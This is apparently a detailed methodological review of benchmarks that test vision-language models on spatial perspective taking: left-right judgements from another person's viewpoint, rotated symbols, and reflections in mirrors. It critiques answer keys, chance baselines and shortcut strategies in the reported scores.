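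"Egocentric" describes the answer, not how the model arrived at it. Only the egocentric option matches the printed text, so a model that reads the card and looks for the same string will choose it without considering anyone's viewpoint. Copying is less of a concern in a left-or-right question, because the camera-frame answer is not written in the picture.

### Testing the parts separately

FlipSet gave 24 of the models two control questions about the same pictures. One asked whether the monkey sees a different string from the one in the image. The other asked what the string would be if rotated by 180°, without mentioning the monkey's view. The average scores were 90.4% for knowing that the views differ, 26.1% for rotation, and 10.3% for the original question, which requires both. FlipSet concludes that models have both abilities but cannot combine them.

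The 90.4% is weak evidence of the first ability. Every example string in the paper changes when rotated, so the correct answer to each is "yes", and a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. Thirteen of the 24 models scored 100%, including two with only half a billion parameters. A better control would include strings such as "69" or "SOS", which look the same after a half turn, so that "no" is sometimes correct.

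The average rotation score of 26.1% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. If models guess evenly whenever they can't rotate a string, that score corresponds to successful rotation on about 1.5% of questions. On average, then, the models had almost no rotation ability to combine with anything else. Seven of the 24 models scored below 12.5% on rotation, less than half the score expected from guessing. Something, most likely the printed string, drew them to wrong answers even when they had no other viewpoint to consider.

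The researchers estimated how well each model should have done on the combined question by multiplying its two control scores. Twenty-two of the 24 models did worse than this estimate, with a median shortfall of 52.3%. But the estimate counts lucky guesses as ability. A model that cannot rotate anything and guesses on the rotation question scores about 25% there. If it also says "yes" to the first control, its predicted score on the combined question is about 25%. If it then copies the printed string whenever the question asks what the monkey sees, it scores 0%. This shortfall would look like a failure to combine two abilities, even though the model had at most one of them.

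The researchers also report that 16 models scored above chance on rotation while staying at or below chance on the combined question. The individual scores in their chart show fewer. Eleven models exceeded 25% on rotation, and nine of those stayed at or below 25% on the combined question.

Some of those nine support the researchers' conclusion better than the averages do. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, rotated the string correctly 53.5% of the time when told to, but gave the rotated string as the monkey's view only 7.4% of the time. The model may have failed to connect rotating a string with taking the monkey's perspective, or it may have interpreted "What does the monkey see on the card?" as a request to read the card.

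Models that were better at rotation tended to do better on the combined question, with a correlation of 0.75. This does not prove that a model needs rotation to take the monkey's viewpoint, because more capable models may be better at both for some other reason, such as reading the card more accurately. A stronger test would be to train one model to rotate strings, change nothing else, and measure whether its answers about the monkey improve.

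### Checking the answer key

The description of FlipSet's pictures conflicts with its answer key, so one of the two must be wrong. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* says the card stands upright on the floor, with the camera facing its front and the monkey facing its back. But the answers in the key are what the monkey would see if the card were lying flat between the monkey and the camera, so that "d" becomes "p".

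| Position of the card | What the monkey sees if the camera sees "d" |
|---|---|
| Flat on the floor | "p" |
| Upright and transparent | "b" |
| Upright, opaque and printed on one side | nothing |
| Upright, opaque and printed on both sides | "d" |

Whether an answer is right can depend on how the card is positioned and printed. For a card with "q" on it, DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat answered that the monkey would see "p". The researchers marked this as an error because the answer in their key is "b", but "p" would be correct if the card were upright and transparent. In another example, deepseek-vl2 reasoned that the number stays the same even though the monkey sees the card from behind. The key lists this as an egocentric error, but the answer would be reasonable for a card printed on both sides.

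Part of the main result holds however the card was positioned. Only 22.6% of all answers were valid options other than the printed string, whereas random choice would give 75%. The models were therefore strongly biased toward the printed string. This bias was a mistake if the photographs match the key and the card lies flat. If the photographs match the description instead, many items have no clearly correct option.

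Answer keys written by a model need even more checking. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to draft descriptions of pictures from two viewpoints. Their prompt included a worked example of a dog facing the observer, with a cat on the right side of the picture. The example's answer wrongly puts the cat on the dog's right instead of its left, which is the kind of error the dataset was meant to correct. GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake in a draft about a man in a boxing stance, placing a woman to his right. The researchers corrected that answer by hand to "back left", and they note that descriptions from the object's viewpoint were particularly prone to errors.

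For computer-generated scenes, a program can calculate the answer from the positions and the heading, and discard objects too close to the line between left and right. For photographs, several people should answer every question independently before any model does. They should look at the pictures rather than a description, because the conflict in FlipSet is visible only to someone who compares the two.

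### Recognising the scene and taking the viewpoint

In *Beyond Recognition*, Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2025) checked the answers by having three research assistants answer every question independently. The assistants agreed more than 99% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The test has 144 photographs, each showing one Lego minifigure and one object. The researchers varied the object's position, whether the figure faced toward or away from it, and whether the camera was at surface level or overhead.

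Nine models answered the same seven questions about every photograph. Three were about the contents of the scene, such as the number of figures. Two asked for compass directions, with north at the top of the picture: where the object was relative to the figure, and which way the figure was facing. The last two asked whether the figure could see the object (Level 1) and where the object was from the figure's perspective (Level 2). Models answered in their own words rather than choosing from options.

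The last column of the table gives the score, calculated from the answer key, that a model would get by giving the best single answer to every question. Góral and colleagues accept more than one direction for diagonal positions, so "front" counts as fully correct for an object in front and to the left.

| Question | GPT-4o | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Other seven models | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
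| Number of figures | 100% | 100% | 94–100% | 100% |
| Compass direction of the object | 98.6% | 95.8% | 80–97% | 35% |
| Compass direction the figure faces | 72.9% | 64.6% | 30–56% | 42% |
| Whether the figure sees the object | 87.5% | 59.0% | 39–56% | 50% |
| Where the object is for the figure | 59.0% | 39.6% | 20–38% | 50% |

The high scores for counting figures prove little, since the answer was always one. The second row is better evidence that the models recognised the scene, because giving the same answer every time could score no more than 35%. Most models could therefore find the figure and the object and say how they were arranged in the picture. They were much worse at judging which way the figure faced, and only GPT-4o did better on the final question than always answering "front" or always answering "back" would.

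The study provides little evidence about left-right reversals, however. Because the figure always faced toward or away from the object, every correct answer to the final question includes "front" or "back". Many models said that objects behind the figure were to its left or right. For a figure in profile, this could be an egocentric error, since an object behind it appears to its left or right in the picture.

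Some errors came from a preference for particular words. GPT-4 Turbo often said that figures faced east. When the researchers removed the objects from 36 pictures, it answered "east" for 31 of them. Adding compass letters to the pictures reduced that number only to 27, and the model also answered "east" for all eight photographs of a real person. A matched set with flipped pictures would reveal such a preference, because flipping a picture changes the correct answer from east to west.

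Other errors came from the wording. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, repeatedly answered that a toy cannot see, despite an instruction in the question to assume that the figure could. This objection or a misidentified object affected 39 of its 144 answers about visibility, which helps explain why it scored below chance. These 39 answers do not show whether the model could work out the figure's line of sight, so a test should count them separately from wrong directions.

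Góral and colleagues tested whether models misjudged what the figure could see because they misjudged which way it faced. They repeated the visibility question with the correct facing direction in the prompt, and scores improved only slightly. A model that knew where the object was needed only to check whether the two directions matched, so most models apparently failed to use the hint. But models may not normally judge visibility by comparing directions. GPT-4o scored higher on what the figure could see than on which compass direction it faced, which suggests that it did not need to name the direction first. The researchers did not give the same hint for the Level 2 question, so the experiment does not show whether knowing the facing direction would help a model tell the figure's left from its right.

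## Varying the angle between the camera and the person

Two of the tests described so far each use only one heading difference. In COMFORT, the woman and the car always stand at 90° to the camera, and in FlipSet, the monkey is always on the opposite side of the card. Testing at one angle can reveal a model's mistakes but little about the rule behind them, because several rules can give the same answers at that angle.

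Testing at both 0° and 180° is better than testing at only one of them, but a model can still pass by swapping left and right whenever the person faces the camera. This rule gives wrong answers only at the angles in between.

### Where to place the object

Testing at intermediate angles doesn't always reveal that a model is using the swap rule. Suppose the salt is directly to the cook's right, in line with their shoulders, and the tester turns the cook and the salt together. The salt stays on the right of the picture until the cook has turned 90°, then crosses to the left. The swap rule starts exchanging left and right at the same point, so it is correct on both sides of 90°, and a tester could try dozens of angles without detecting it.

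The rule fails when the salt is closer to straight ahead. Let β be the angle, seen from above, between the cook's line of sight and the salt, and let φ again be the cook's clockwise turn. For salt one unit away, the horizontal position in the picture is sin(φ + β) if the salt is on the cook's right and sin(φ − β) if it is on their left. Both are positive when φ is between β and 180° − β, so the salt appears on the right of the picture whichever side of the cook it is on. Any rule that uses only left and right in the picture then gives the same answer for both positions, and is wrong for one of them.

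| Angle β from straight ahead | Heading differences at which the swap rule fails on half of the questions | Swap rule's score over all angles |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 15° to 165° | 58% |
| 45° | 45° to 135° | 75% |
| 75° | 75° to 105° | 92% |
| 90° | none | 100% |

The same holds for objects behind the cook, with β measured from straight behind. Surtees and colleagues showed students pictures in which β was 45°, so the swap rule would have failed on half of the pictures with camera angles of 60° and 120°.

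When β is small, a model can take the cook's viewpoint perfectly and still answer wrongly because it slightly misjudged the cook's heading. With the salt at 15°, an error of 16° can be enough. A test therefore needs both small and large values of β, scored separately.

### Turning a figure through the full circle

Prunty and colleagues based the most detailed test of this kind on the figure pictures used to test people. A program drew a person from above, in the middle of a room with coloured walls, with a symbol such as "6" or "p" on the floor. A person facing the top of the picture has a heading difference of 0°, and one facing the bottom has a difference of 180°. The person's headings covered the full 360°, and each model answered 27,000 questions.

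The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The versions tested dated from July 2024 to April 2025, so they were already old when the study appeared in March 2026. The results are therefore more useful for showing patterns of error than for measuring what current models can do.

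Two sets of control questions checked whether the models could read the pictures. The models identified the symbol correctly 82% to 91% of the time and its side of the picture 85% to 100% of the time. They had more trouble with the person's heading, despite the arrow the researchers had added. When asked which side of the picture was directly in front of the person, they were right 61% to 75% of the time. Some of those questions were unfair, because a person facing a corner faces two sides about equally. Without the figures that faced within 10° of a corner, the range was 68% to 84%.

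The first test asked whether the symbol was in front of the person or behind, and whether the person could see it. People are no slower at these judgements when the angle is large. On the front-or-behind question, o3 was also unaffected by the angle, scoring 74% to 76% throughout. But o4-mini scored 99% below 45°, 97% above 135°, and only 82% to 84% in between. It did worst when the person faced the right of the picture, which would have been harder to see if the researchers had reported only the averages for left-facing and right-facing figures combined.

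The second test included the question "Is the number or letter on the person's left or right?" The symbol was always in front of the person, no more than 30° to either side, so we can calculate how the two shortcuts would have scored. The last two rows of the table assume that every symbol was 20° to one side.

| Left or right? | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 53% | 43% | 25% |
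| GPT-4o | 78% | 59% | 44% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 86% | 66% | 63% | 80% |
| o3 | 61% | 56% | 50% | 66% |
| Always answering in the camera frame | 72% | 50% | 50% | 28% |
| Swap rule | 72% | 50% | 50% | 72% |

A different offset within the cone would change the outer two columns of the calculated rows but not the middle two. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini score close to what a model would if it always answered in the camera frame. The two reasoning models' scores instead recover at large angles, as the swap rule's would.

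Prunty and colleagues attribute that recovery to simple mirroring strategies. This explanation fits o3 reasonably well. Its scores are lower than the swap rule's at both ends, but it also gave unusable answers to 11% of the control questions about left and right, and the same problem probably lowered its scores here. The explanation fits o4-mini less well, because in the middle two bands that model scored 13 to 16 points above the 50% that the swap rule would achieve. It must sometimes have used more than the picture's left and right.

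The second test also asked which symbol the person saw. Each symbol was the right way up for the person, so a "6" from the person's side could look like a "9" in the picture.

| Which symbol does the person see? | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 51% | 21% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 28% | 34% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 45% | 28% | 32% | 57% |
| o3 | 60% | 37% | 33% | 72% |

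Around the full circle, the scores of o3 and o4-mini peak at 0° and 180° and dip on either side, which Prunty and colleagues call an M-shaped profile. One would expect the peak at 180° from a model that has learned to turn a "6" into a "9" for someone opposite the camera.

The low scores at 0° are stranger, because below 45° a model can usually answer by reading the symbol as it appears in the picture. GPT-4o read upright symbols correctly 91% of the time in the control questions, but scored only 31% at 0°. It probably rotated symbols that needed no rotation. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it included an instruction to pay attention to whether numbers appear as "6" or "9" from different angles. GPT-4o's rise from 31% to 54% is therefore poor evidence that it takes an opposite viewpoint better than a shared one.

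### Combining side and appearance

In the third test, the person had one symbol to their left and another to their right. The model was asked which number or letter the person could see on a given side, so it had to choose the correct symbol and report how it looked to the person. Chance accuracy was 25%.

| Symbol on the person's left or right | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
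| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 36% | 12% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 42% | 17% | 2% |
| o4-mini | 80% | 47% | 25% | 28% |
| o3 | 77% | 52% | 27% | 31% |

All four models did much worse at large angles, where even the reasoning models scored close to chance. GPT-4o fell from 75% to 2%, which is too far below chance to be guessing.

GPT-4o's results on the separate questions do not predict this pattern. Below 45°, it gave the correct side 78% of the time and the correct symbol 31%. If those successes were independent, it would have got both right about 25% of the time, but it scored 75% on the combined question. Above 135°, the same calculation predicts about 10%, but GPT-4o scored 2%. It must have approached the combined question differently from the separate ones. The simplest explanation is that it found the symbol on the named side of the picture and read it as printed. That method works when the person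 faces the top of the picture but gets both parts wrong when they face the bottom.

A tester therefore can't add up a model's scores on simple questions to estimate how it will handle an instruction that depends on several of them. The model may switch to another method when the question is longer.

### "From my point of view" and "from your point of view"

Prunty and colleagues also adapted the director task. The model sees a set of shelves with 16 compartments, and a user on the opposite side asks for an object, such as the leftmost star. Some compartments have opaque backs, so the user can't see into them. The model answers with the object's column and row, labelled from the model's side.

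The user always faces the model, so the heading difference is always 180° and the swap rule would normally give the right answer every time. To prevent this, the researchers added either "from my point of view" or "from your point of view" to the request. If the user says "the leftmost star from my point of view", the model has to choose the star farthest to its own right. If the user says "from your point of view", it has to choose the star farthest to its own left. A model that always swaps left and right gets the second request wrong, and one that never swaps gets the first wrong.

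"Topmost" and "bottommost" served as controls, because up and down are the same from both sides. The table shows accuracy in cases where no object hidden from the user also fitted the description. It combines results from pictures and from a text version that listed the contents of each compartment.

| Model | Left or right, "from your point of view" | Left or right, "from my point of view" | Top or bottom, "from my point of view" |
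|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53% | 1% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 29% | 62% |
| o4-mini | 95% | 19% | 94% |
| o3 | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The results for o4-mini show that a model can do well on one task and poorly on another. With the figure seen from above, it gave the correct side 80% of the time at large angles. On this task, it nearly always succeeded from its own point of view but usually failed from the user's. When models other than o3 got the user's left or right wrong, they often chose an object too far toward the opposite end of the shelf, which suggests that they had kept their own left and right.

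The wording had no such effect on o3, so o3 was not swapping left and right automatically. But it could have used a slightly better rule, such as "swap if the user says 'my'", which works for anyone standing directly opposite. The task does not test a user standing at the corner of the shelves, and o3 answered only 50% of left-or-right questions correctly when the figure was at an angle between 90° and 135°. A stronger version would test both wordings with the user in several positions.

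Hidden objects caused more trouble for o3. With "topmost" and "bottommost", its accuracy fell from 97% to 51% when an object the user could not see also fitted the description. When the request also used the user's left or right, its accuracy was only about 25%, calculated from the study's regression coefficients. Adults in the original human experiments had some difficulty too, but less than o3. They reached for a hidden object on about a fifth of the critical trials.

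Weak vision explains only part of this. A competing hidden object reduced the four models' average accuracy from 74% to 29% with pictures and from 95% to 42% with text. The text version marked every blocked compartment, so the models had the information they needed but often failed to use it.

### Views from the side and from behind

Newer models show a similar difference between half turns and quarter turns. In *SpinBench*, Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues (2026) tested 43 vision-language models on 2,739 questions about rotation and viewpoint. The main perspective-taking questions have no person in them. A model sees two objects on a table from the front and has to identify which would be closer when viewed from the back, or which would be on the left or right when viewed from either side.

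| Model | View from the back | View from the side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 57% |
| o4-mini | 97% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 69% |
| People | 98% | 94% |

Each question had two options, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-5, released by OpenAI in 2025, scored highest overall among the models but did much worse than people on side views. A model can handle the view from the back by swapping "closer" and "farther", but for a side view it has to turn them into "left" and "right", and which becomes which depends on the side the new viewer is on. People found the side views only slightly harder.

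Zhang and colleagues also asked a version of the question that stated in words which object was closer in the front view, so GPT-5 no longer needed the picture. Its score on side views rose only from 69% to 76%, so misjudging depth in the picture is not the main reason for its errors.

Averaging results from the left and right views can hide a systematic mistake. When the starting arrangement was described in words, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was correct about 92% of the time for views from the left and 15% of the time for views from the right. Its average was close to the 50% expected from random guessing, but guessing would have scored about 50% on each side. Qwen seems to have interpreted "closer" as the same side wherever the viewer stood.

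Step-by-step reasoning helped more with half turns than with quarter turns. With no starting arrangement in the prompt, written reasoning raised the score of Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a small model from Nvidia, from 33% to 65% for the view from the back, but only from 44% to 51% for side views. Prunty and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier study, in which reasoning improved GPT-4o's perspective taking only at 180°. Each comparison uses a single model, so differences in size or training can't explain the improvement. Written reasoning seems to make a model more likely to reverse a direction when it should, but a quarter turn takes more than that.

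Another task was to choose which of three computer-generated pictures showed the table from a given side. GPT-5 chose correctly 48% of the time, compared with 91% for people and 33% for guessing. The task required recognising the whole arrangement from another side, so a rule about a single pair of words was less useful.

*SpinBench* also includes questions in which the model sees two photographs of someone's head, before and after a turn, and has to identify which way the person turned, either from the viewer's perspective or from the person's own. Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct 97% of the time for the viewer's perspective and 17% for the person's, close to what it would score by always answering in the camera frame. GPT-5 scored 81% and 78%. But the people who took the test scored only 62% for the viewer's perspective and 81% for the person's, so they may have misunderstood some of the questions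 about the viewer's perspective. Gemini's high score on those questions may reflect a strong preference for the camera frame more than an ability to follow the wording.

Models do worse at 90° than at 180° on the table-top questions. These questions use only quarter and half turns, so they don't show whether accuracy changes gradually or suddenly between those angles.

### Whether rotation scores predict perspective taking

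In people, mental rotation and perspective taking are partly separate abilities. The evidence on models is more limited, but it also suggests that a score on one is a poor substitute for a score on the other.

*SpinBench* includes a mental rotation task that shows an object, specifies a turn such as 135° clockwise, and asks which of four pictures shows the result. Zhang and colleagues note that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the top two scores on mental rotation and were also among the best at perspective taking. But when the objects were household products, o4-mini chose the correct picture only 29% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5 scored 59% and people 75%. On the table-top views, however, o4-mini scored within two points of GPT-5, at 97% from the back and 67% from the side. Some models may rank highly on both tasks because more capable models tend to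 do better at most tasks.

*Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, July 2026) tests rotation differently. Models see a stack of identical objects, such as boxes or soup cans. For the rotation question, they must say how many of the visible objects would be out of sight after a turn of 90° or 180°. This question doesn't involve left and right or another person.

| Model | 90°, own answer | 180°, own answer | 90°, five options |
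|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 3.5% | 2.8% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 15.9% | 14.1% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.1% | 31.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.8% | 35.1% | 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.1% | 36.4% | 41.7% |
| People | 46.4% | 45.8% | 96.5% |

At 90°, the models scored between 3.5% and 40.1%. When people had to produce a number themselves, they were right less than half the time, only six points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. When choosing from five pictures, people were almost perfect, while Claude hardly improved. People may have understood the rotation but miscounted, or misunderstood what to count until they saw the options. The multiple-choice gap of about 55 points is therefore a better measure of how far Claude trails people.

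Every model in *Spatial-IQ* did slightly worse at 180° than at 90° when it gave its own answer. *SpinBench* found the opposite pattern. The results probably differ because a model can't answer the *Spatial-IQ* questions by reversing a word. It has to work out how the stack is arranged to find the objects that a half turn would hide. The high scores at 180° in other tests may therefore be due to the questions rather than to half turns being easy.

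In *Spatial-IQ*, Qwen3.5-27B scored highest of the models on counting every object in a stack, including hidden ones, but came seventh of eight on rotation. Claude came first on rotation and third on counting. Models can rank differently even on two tasks about the same stacks, so their scores on rotating a stack probably don't predict much about how well they can find someone's left.

### Photographs and imagined viewpoints

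Computer-generated pictures let a tester control the angle exactly, but people who ask for help send photographs. *LeRF* (Xiao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that draws a person's axes onto a picture, and compares it with unmodified models on three benchmarks. The September 2026 comparison includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The system cards for these models date from July 2026 (OpenAI) and June 2026 (Anthropic). Both companies have since released stronger models, so the scores don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do.

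OmniSpatial groups its perspective-taking questions by viewpoint: the camera's, that of a person or object in the scene, and that of an imagined observer, such as someone standing in front of a refrigerator. ViewSpatial-Bench includes questions about where objects are from a person's viewpoint and about which way people face. The "medium" and "high" settings control how much a model reasons before it answers.

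| Model | OmniSpatial: camera | OmniSpatial: person or object | OmniSpatial: imagined observer | ViewSpatial: where the object is | ViewSpatial: facing direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (medium) | 81% | 56% | 53% | 77% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (medium) | 83% | 50% | 46% | 70% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (medium) | 80% | 43% | 49% | 51% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (high) | 84% | 48% | 46% | 60% | 52% |
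| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 47% | 45% | 66% | 56% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 74% | 35% | 40% | 44% | 60% |

All of these models scored much higher from the camera's viewpoint than from any other. The gap between the camera's viewpoint and that of a person or object in the scene was 25 points for GPT-5.6 Terra and at least 36 for Claude Sonnet 5. Part of the gap may come from the questions themselves, because OmniSpatial does not ask the same question about the same picture from each viewpoint. Asking matched questions would show how much the change of viewpoint itself lowers the score.

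Xiao and colleagues also give examples of individual mistakes. For one photograph, the question is where a person in red shorts is from the viewpoint of a person with red gloves. The correct answer is "right", but Qwen3.5-9B and two comparison systems answered "left", which is where the person in red shorts appears to the camera. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples do not show how often it occurs.

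Small differences between models in the OmniSpatial columns mean little. The percentages are consistent with sets of 102 questions about the camera's viewpoint, 376 about a person or object, and 83 about an imagined observer. With 83 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 points. Claude Sonnet 5's drop from 49% to 46% on imagined observers when it reasons more amounts to three questions. Its improvement on ViewSpatial-Bench with more reasoning, from 51% to 60%, is larger.

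GPT-5.6 Terra gave an object's direction from a person's viewpoint correctly 77% of the time but the person's facing direction only 45% of the time. This is surprising because the first task seems to require the second. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern in Góral and colleagues' tests with toy figures. Models may use a person's orientation without being able to report it in the form a question requires, or the facing questions may be harder. In either case, a model can score higher on left-or-right questions than on facing direction.

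GLM-4.6V-Flash did better than both versions of GPT-5.6 on facing direction but worse on object location. It also scored at chance on the multiple-choice rotation questions in *Spatial-IQ*, which also suggests that a model that does better on one of these skills won't necessarily do better on the others.

The third benchmark, 3DSRBench, covers the orientation of objects and the spatial relations between them. The two versions of GPT-5.6 scored 60% and 63% on orientation, and 55% and 56% on relations between objects. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 35% to 43% on orientation and 45% to 47% on relations. These categories are broader than perspective taking, so some wrong answers may be to questions that don't require taking another viewpoint.

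The comparison groups these scores by question type, not by heading difference, so a figure such as 77% is hard to interpret. If people faced every direction equally often and objects were spread evenly around them, the swap rule would be correct on 75% of left-or-right questions. The photographs and questions in ViewSpatial-Bench may not be spread that way, so the overall score is not evidence that GPT-5.6 Terra uses the rule, but it doesn't rule it out either. Testers who work with photographs could estimate each person's heading and the object's offset from straight ahead, then report accuracy separately for the pictures on which the swap rule fails.

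## Testing mirrors and mirrored video

The swap rule can fail when the figure facing the camera is a reflection. Suppose someone exercises in front of a wall mirror while a phone films them from behind. When they raise their left hand, it appears on the left of the picture, both on their real body and in the mirror. The reflection faces the camera, so a model that used the swap rule would call the raised hand a right hand.

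Mirrors are common in homes. *Mirror3D* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) found them in 79 of the 90 homes in one collection of indoor scans. To give directions in a room with a mirror, a model has to notice the mirror, match each reflection to the object that produced it, and infer where the real object is. A model could recognise that a jar is a reflection and still send someone toward the mirror to get it.

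### Where the real object is

A plane mirror reverses only the direction perpendicular to the glass. On a floor plan measured in metres, the camera is at the origin, +y is straight ahead and +x is to the camera's right. If a mirror faces the camera from 3 metres ahead, an object at (x, y) has its reflection at (x, 6 − y).

| Object | Real position | Apparent position of its reflection |
|---|---|---|
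| Kettle, in front of the camera | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, 4) |
| Jar, behind the camera | (1, −1) | (1, 7) |

The camera sees the kettle directly but sees the jar only in the mirror. A point's horizontal position in a picture is proportional to x divided by y, which is 0.25 for the kettle and about 0.14 for the jar's reflection. The jar therefore appears to the left of the kettle, and 5 metres beyond it, but it is actually behind the camera and half a metre farther right than the kettle.

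This mirror left every x unchanged, so the usual saying that mirrors swap left and right doesn't help here. A mirror on the right-hand wall, at x = 2, would instead show each object at (4 − x, y), reversing left-right order and preserving depth, so a model has to account for which way the mirror faces.

For a reflected person, the error is more regular. In the earlier formula, an object at offset (a, b) from a person is on their right if a cos φ − b sin φ is positive. A mirror facing the camera changes b to −b and the apparent heading from φ to 180° − φ, so the formula gives

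a cos(180° − φ) + b sin(180° − φ) = −(a cos φ − b sin φ)

A model that mistook the reflection for a second person, and took that person's viewpoint perfectly, would reverse left and right at every angle.

### MIRA-Bench

In *When Depth Lies* (October 2026), Yin, Guo and colleagues present MIRA-Bench, a test with 14,140 questions about 1,011 images of 525 scenes. The reflective surfaces include plane and convex mirrors, vehicle side mirrors, glass, water and screens. Each image comes with a depth map, which records a distance for every point in the picture.

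The researchers tested ten models on eight tasks. For the main results, every model received the picture and the depth map, with the outline of each reflective surface marked on both. People answered a representative subset of the questions, either with or without depth maps. The table includes Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the highest overall score, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Task | Guessing | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | People, no depth | People, with depth |
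|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the object visible directly, in a reflection, or both? | 12.3% | 30.5% | 37.4% | 85.1% | 92.3% |
| Which object matches this reflection? | 15.0% | 42.7% | 48.4% | 82.3% | 90.5% |
| Where is the real object? | 3.7% | 17.7% | 16.8% | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| How many objects are in this direction? | 2.5% | 22.7% | 18.4% | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| Does the reflection reveal more of the object? | 25.0% | 48.2% | 67.7% | 90.8% | 92.1% |
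| Is the object reachable? | 33.3% | 64.3% | 66.9% | 92.2% | 94.4% |
| What is the best next movement? | 16.7% | 9.7% | 39.6% | 91.5% | 94.9% |
| Does this movement risk a collision? | 33.3% | 54.3% | 60.0% | 90.2% | 91.5% |
| All questions | 14.1% | 32.3% | 40.1% | 85.0% | 90.7% |

The human scores came from annotators. The team that labelled the images had eight hours of training, so if the same people took the test, untrained people might score lower. But people beat the best model by about 45 points without depth maps and 51 with them, which is probably too much for training alone to explain.

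The outlines marked every mirror, so the main results show little about whether models notice mirrors by themselves. When Yin and colleagues compared inputs for Qwen3.5-9B, adding the outlines to the picture raised its overall score only from 30.3% to 31.3%. Either finding the mirrors was not its main difficulty, or it made little use of the outlines.

The visibility task combines three yes-or-no questions about one object: whether it is visible only in a reflection, only directly, or both ways. Models had to answer all three correctly to get credit. The 12.3% score for guessing applies to a model that guesses each answer separately. A model that ignored mirrors would not do this. If it treated every object as visible only directly, it would pass every item for which that was true. Gemini's 37.4% is therefore weaker evidence that it recognises reflections than the comparison with 12.3% suggests.

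Models were much worse at inferring where the real object is than at matching it to its reflection. An answer has three parts: left, right or aligned; above, below or aligned; and in front, behind or at the same depth. All three have to be correct, so guessing succeeds once in 27 tries. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 22.3%, and the six open models scored between 0.4% and 4.4%. If errors in the three parts were independent, 22.3% would mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro got each part right about 61% of the time. Separate scores for each part would be more informative. In the kitchen layout, for example, a model that treated the jar's reflection as a real object would get left-right and depth wrong but height right.

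All of these directions are in the camera frame, so a high score on MIRA-Bench would not show that a model could tell someone facing the camera which way to reach.

### Choosing a movement

The next-movement task is the closest to giving an instruction, because the model must choose how the camera should move to approach an object or to see a reflected object better. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 39.6%, and none of the other nine models exceeded 15.0%. Yin and colleagues put chance at 16.7%, which corresponds to six options, but their question template lists ten, including "turn around", "not sure" and "none". With ten options, guessing would score 10%, so GPT-5.4's 9.7% may be at chance rather than below it.

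Some answers marked wrong may have been reasonable. "Move backward" and "turn around" would both be sensible first steps toward the jar behind the camera, but the answer key lists only one. People agreed with the key more than 90% of the time, so such cases can explain only a small part of the models' errors. A useful follow-up would count how often models chose "move forward" for objects behind the camera, the expected error if they mistook the reflection for the object.

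GPT-5.4 often made wrong decisions about objects it had located correctly. Yin and colleagues found that it got 45.3% of reachability and movement questions wrong when it had correctly answered the linked questions about the same object's visibility and position.

### When depth data misleads

One would expect a depth map to help with judging whether a movement could cause a collision. For Qwen3.5-9B, it did the opposite.

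| Input | Collision questions correct |
|---|---|
| Picture only | 52.6% |
| Picture and mirror outlines | 45.7% |
| Picture and depth map | 36.0% |
| Picture, depth map and mirror outlines | 38.3% |

According to Yin and colleagues, false distances caused the fall from 52.6% to 36.0%. A depth sensor pointed at a mirror can report the distance to the glass plus the distance from the glass to the object. In the kitchen layout, the jar 1 metre behind the camera could appear in the map about 7 metres ahead. A model that relied on the map would treat a step backward as safe. Other readings may be missing because many sensors need a strong signal to return from a surface. Tan and colleagues explain that mirrors can return no signal or a highly unreliable one.

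As a control, Yin and colleagues tested Qwen on 10,000 spatial questions about scenes without reflections. Adding depth lowered its score by only 0.55 points, so a second kind of input is not enough by itself to cause a large drop. But the questions were about spatial relations, not collisions, so the control doesn't measure how depth affects collision judgements in a room without mirrors.

The mirror outlines also complicate the explanation. Adding them to the picture lowered the collision score by about 7 points, even though they contain no false distances. The percentages are consistent with a set of 175 questions, in which case the difference would be 12 answers for the outlines and 29 for the depth map. The difference for the outlines could be due to chance, but the one for the depth map probably isn't.

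Adding the depth map may also have changed how often Qwen gave each answer. The options were "yes", "no" and "not sure". If the correct answer was always "yes" or "no", a model that always gave the more common one would score at least 50%, so 52.6% is weak evidence that Qwen was judging collisions. A count of each answer with and without depth would show whether the map caused errors about particular objects or made Qwen answer "not sure" more often.

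Depth information can hurt performance in mirror scenes, but it sometimes helps. It raised people's overall score from 85.0% to 90.7%. SpatialRGPT, a model designed to use depth, improved from 37.5% to 39.3% on questions about single objects.

### Using a mirror to learn about oneself

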